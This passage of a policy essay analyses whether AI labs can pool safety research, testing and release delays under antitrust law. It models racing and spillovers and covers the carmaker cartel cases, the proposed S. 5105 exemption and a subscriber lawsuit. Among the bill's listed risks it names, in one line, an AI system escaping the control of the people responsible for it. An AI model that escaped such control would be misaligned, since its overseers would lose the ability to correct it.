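The model also leaves out speed. A lab may neglect safety because it wants to release its AI system first, however much it spends on research. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that race in *Racing to the Precipice*, and Felstead cites their finding that enmity between developers can make a disaster more likely. If working together reduces the enmity, joint research might help even if it produces few findings.

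How much labs compete on safety is disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this competition is strong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company with responsible practices attracts the best staff and its rivals then copy them. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice.

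If that is right, pooling could do harm. When w = 0.9, nine tenths of what a lab gains from safety comes from its rival. Even an RJV cartel, the best arrangement in all the earlier examples, then lowers effective research from 0.50 to 0.40. The labs would still want the cartel, because they save more on research than they lose.

Amodei has an interest in the story, since it is also the argument for Anthropic's existence, and a chief executive's recollection of recruits is weak evidence. He also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. But if the account is right, labs could limit the damage from pooling by sharing technical findings while still competing over visible practices. Recruits and customers respond to practices they can see, such as a promise to let outsiders test a model, and know much less about which lab found a particular flaw. Common standards are riskier,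 because a lab that meets the industry's minimum may stop trying to do better.

### Research that also improves the product

Some safety research makes models more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots useful enough to sell. The labs say they want to make the AI race safer, but pooling such work could speed it up.

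In the model, a commercial benefit raises v, so labs will do more of this research without encouragement. If faster progress also endangers outsiders, h falls and can become negative. With v = 1 and h = −1, the optimum is no research, but cooperation raises the amount labs do from 1 to 1.8.

The type of research the labs pool therefore matters more than the amount. The Forum's agreement mostly avoids the problem, since a list of known attacks is of little use for building a better model. Felstead's proposal to exchange alignment methods is more exposed to it, because a method that makes a model follow its developers' intentions more closely also makes it a better product. Joint testing falls between the two. It can reveal a rival's weaknesses without revealing how to build its model, although testers who work on unreleased models will learn what the rival plans to release.

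### Research that labs already publish

Labs publish a good deal of safety research, and Amodei's Race to the Top relies on other companies adopting it. When β is already 0.8, an agreement to share everything adds little. With w = 0, such an agreement raises effective research only from 1.8 to 2.0, while joint budgets without extra sharing raise it to 3.24. Publication therefore strengthens the case for joint budgets, which labs have mostly avoided, and weakens the case for the information sharing they have agreed to.

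But labs can't safely publish everything. A working jailbreak or a test for weapons knowledge would help attackers, and the Forum plans to develop tools too sensitive to release. Labs also keep quiet about unreleased models. For findings that would otherwise stay inside one company, β starts near 0, and full sharing raises effective research from 1 to 2 even if no lab spends more.

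## What antitrust law allows AI companies to do together

AI companies in the United States can probably already do most joint safety research legally. The main law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, and they usually allow research agreements but not agreements to hold products back. The legal risk therefore rises as companies move from sharing test results to funding a common laboratory, testing each other's unreleased models and, finally, agreeing to delay a release.

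### What worries antitrust lawyers

The most serious antitrust concern is an agreement to limit output. Competitors who agree to sell less can charge more, and agreeing to delay a product has much the same effect. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily treat such limits as illegal per se because they are very likely to harm competition. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case, however, because college sports teams have to agree on some things before they can play each other. AI companies would have trouble making that argument, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

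Research partners may normally divide their work, so one lab could study biological weapons while another studies cyberattacks. But if the labs also agreed that one would sell to hospitals and the other to banks, they would be dividing a market, and a court would probably condemn that agreement without hearing their reasons for it.

Exchanges of information are harder to judge. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that they are not illegal in themselves, so their legality depends partly on what the companies exchange. Companies can share a jailbreak without revealing prices or plans, but a test report on an unreleased model can reveal plans. A company that knows its rival is six months behind can slow its own development.

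### Why public safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, and an association of competitors could not decide otherwise for its own industry. Under the rule of reason, a court judges an agreement by its effect on competition, so it has no obvious way to take into account the lives that the agreement might save.

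Joint safety research is awkward to defend under antitrust law because it mostly benefits people who are not customers. Companies can still point to its benefits to competition. Common tests, for example, let customers compare models, and pooled research may produce a better model sooner. But companies can't argue that competition itself makes AI dangerous, which is the main argument for slowing down. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation.

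### Two cases against carmakers

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over their cooperation on pollution controls. The companies had pooled their research since the 1950s and let each other use the resulting patents without royalties. The Department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing pollution-control devices and to install them only on dates they had all accepted. For example, it alleged that they could have fitted a device to control crankcase fumes on 1962 models nationwide but agreed to wait until 1963.

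The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything. The settlement barred them from jointly delaying pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on them. Since no court ruled on the facts, the case is a weak legal precedent. But the alleged behaviour is close to what Katz's model of royalty-free licensing predicts.

The European Commission's case against German carmakers is stronger, because the companies admitted what they had done. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen's group and BMW €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. From 2009 to 2014 the companies' engineers met to discuss a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and on how far a car should go between refills, and they assured each other that nobody would clean exhaust better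 than the law required. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development.

The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, including a standard filler neck, quality standards for the fluid and a shared software platform for dosing it. The companies could legally develop the technology together, but they broke the law when they agreed to limit how much of it they used.

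AI companies could make the same mistake if they agreed on a set of safety tests and promised not to test more thoroughly, so that nobody fell behind. This would suppress competition on safety, which Amodei's Race to the Top depends on. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would face less legal risk if it set minimum standards and left each member free to exceed them. The European decision doesn't bind American courts, but the labs also sell in Europe.

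### The missing guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included safe harbours, which set out conditions under which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC.

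In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. Just Security reports that RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other organisations asked them to address AI security. By August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, and in November antitrust experts were still calling for it.

The 1984 Act is still available, but Just Security argues that its notices are of little use for AI. Researchers who find a dangerous flaw may need to call a counterpart at another company the same day, with no contract to notify. That objection is fair for unplanned calls between companies with no existing agreement, but less convincing for companies that work together regularly, since they could sign one standing agreement, notify it once and exchange findings under it for years. The Frontier Model Forum's members already have an agreement of this kind. Companies that don't file lose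 only the Act's limit on damages.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a specific plan. The replies often take months, according to Just Security, but in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects during the covid-19 pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same promise for AI safety without any new law.

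Faster guidance still wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing, because guidance only describes what the federal agencies intend to do. This is partly why the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an explicit antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The agencies had announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but companies remained nervous.

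### The bill in Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, modelled a bill on the 2015 law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or S. 5105, dates from July 23, 2026, and has a companion in the House. It covers the risk that an AI system could:

- be stolen, copied or turned into a weapon by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
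- help somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure;
- escape the control of the people responsible for it;
- improve itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- be open to unauthorised access that leads to one of them or benefits one of those countries.

The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about a listed risk, where assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce such a risk. In both cases that must be their "exclusive purpose", although the bill defines the term to allow an insubstantial amount of anything else. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses.

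Companies planning a delay would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for an answer. The notice would stay secret, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

If somebody sued, the companies would have to show that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and solely to reduce a listed risk. The bill is therefore a weaker safe harbour than it first appears, because purpose is a question of fact and a plaintiff could demand years of internal emails before a court decided it. Still, companies that proved their purpose would win under the bill, which they might not under *Professional Engineers*.

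The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block a court order if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions would probably increase the listed risks overall. But if the companies had a proper purpose and the delay made AI even slightly safer, the Attorney General could not stop it because its harm to customers far outweighed the safety benefit. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

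Another gap in the bill concerns newcomers. The exemption for sharing explicitly excludes price fixing, division of markets, boycotts and exchanges of price information, but the bill has no such list for delays. Companies would still have to show that a delay served only to reduce risk, which ought to rule out most abuses, but an explicit list would be easier to enforce.

### Four arrangements under three laws

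The table shows how the law treats four things that AI companies might do together.

| | Sherman Act | 1984 Act as amended | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety test results | Rule of reason, low risk | Covered | Exempt if the tests concern a listed risk |
| Jointly funded safety laboratory | Rule of reason, more risk if every frontier lab joins | Covered, and easy to notify | Exempt if nearly all the work concerns listed risks |
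| Testing each other's unreleased models | Rule of reason, with sensitive information the main risk | Testing covered, most information about release plans not | Exempt if the work concerns a listed risk and internal controls are in place |
| Agreement to delay a release | May be illegal per se | Not covered | Exempt after written notice |

Sharing test results is the easiest case, as long as the companies leave out prices and release plans. The bill would add legal certainty for the most dangerous subjects, but not for everything called AI safety. For example, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they looked at how often the models made up facts. The bill doesn't list that as a risk in itself, so ordinary antitrust law would still apply to that part of the work.

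Congress wrote the 1984 Act with joint laboratories in mind. A joint laboratory needs a written contract anyway, so the filing adds little work. The main concern is size, because there are only a handful of frontier labs. If all of them joined, the laboratory might not have the three independent competitors that the old guidelines required for their safe harbour. The members should also remain free to do their own safety research, because the Act doesn't protect unnecessary restrictions on it.

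S. 5105 suits a joint laboratory less well than simple sharing. Its exemption could cover shared computing power and staff, but much alignment research also improves the product. A laboratory that invented the next version of reinforcement learning from human feedback would have trouble showing that the method's commercial value was insubstantial. It might be better off under the 1984 Act, which does not exclude research that makes money.

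Companies could reduce the legal risk of testing each other's unreleased models by using testers who don't work on competing products and having them report only the faults. An independent tester would be safer still. But the companies should not give each other a veto over releases, because that would turn the test into an agreement about output.

The legal risk of a delay agreement also depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then stop work on similar models. There is little risk if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, because the labs have no agreement. If they sign a contract with each other, a court could treat it as a plain limit on output. The risk is somewhere in between if each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor.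 The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

The 1984 Act doesn't help here, because it excludes agreements about how members market their own products. A law that required labs to stop at a certain level of danger would help because, as Felstead points out, obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

### The dispute over an exemption

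On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate on limiting the rate of progress. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), he wanted the US government to mediate these discussions or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

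They may have been thinking of different kinds of conversation. Companies can discuss safety research without a waiver, but they need one much more if the conversation is meant to end in an agreement to slow down.

Three days later Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would protect existing companies by keeping new competitors out. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the same suspicion more widely in the administration. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

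The suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on the two requests going together. If the leading companies only slowed down, their smaller rivals would catch up, which is one reason Anthropic doesn't want to pause alone. A slowdown protects the leaders only if something else, such as regulation, also holds the others back.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the case relies largely on public statements. Elon Musk replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation.

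They argue that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that this makes a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of ten million people. The loss is $20 million a month, which a court would triple to $60 million.

The case has two obvious weaknesses. Agreeing with an essay is not the same as agreeing to do what it proposes, although Altman also committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. The plaintiffs also concede in their complaint that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product. However, they cite OpenAI's statement that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. That work may be entirely legal, but it has become evidence in an antitrust suit, which is what cautious company lawyers fear. As of October 3, the companies had not responded to the complaint, and the court had not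 certified a class of subscribers. The first case conference is due on December 23.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about safety agreements that slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that the most common answer was to reject a formal exemption but welcome guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

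The experts are probably right about research. Clear guidance and quick answers from the agencies would remove much of the doubt about sharing results, running a laboratory or testing a rival's model. They would help much less with agreements to delay a release, because the agencies can't tell a court to ignore the per se rule. The case for S. 5105 therefore rests mainly on its most controversial part, which covers those agreements. The Just Security article makes that case well, using the example of companies that want to give the government more time to examine a model but fear losing ground to each other. However, the article is not neutral, because it comes from people who advised the bill's sponsors.

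Schiff and Banks had first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Their amendment would have let companies exchange information to coordinate a delay (Congressional Record, July 13, 2026). S. 5105 followed ten days later and also covered the agreement to delay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. But Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*).

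The defence bill was still unfinished in mid-November, when Democrats were fighting over a different provision (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Banks and utilities also wanted to use the bill to extend the 2015 cybersecurity protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). S. 5105 is still pending, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.
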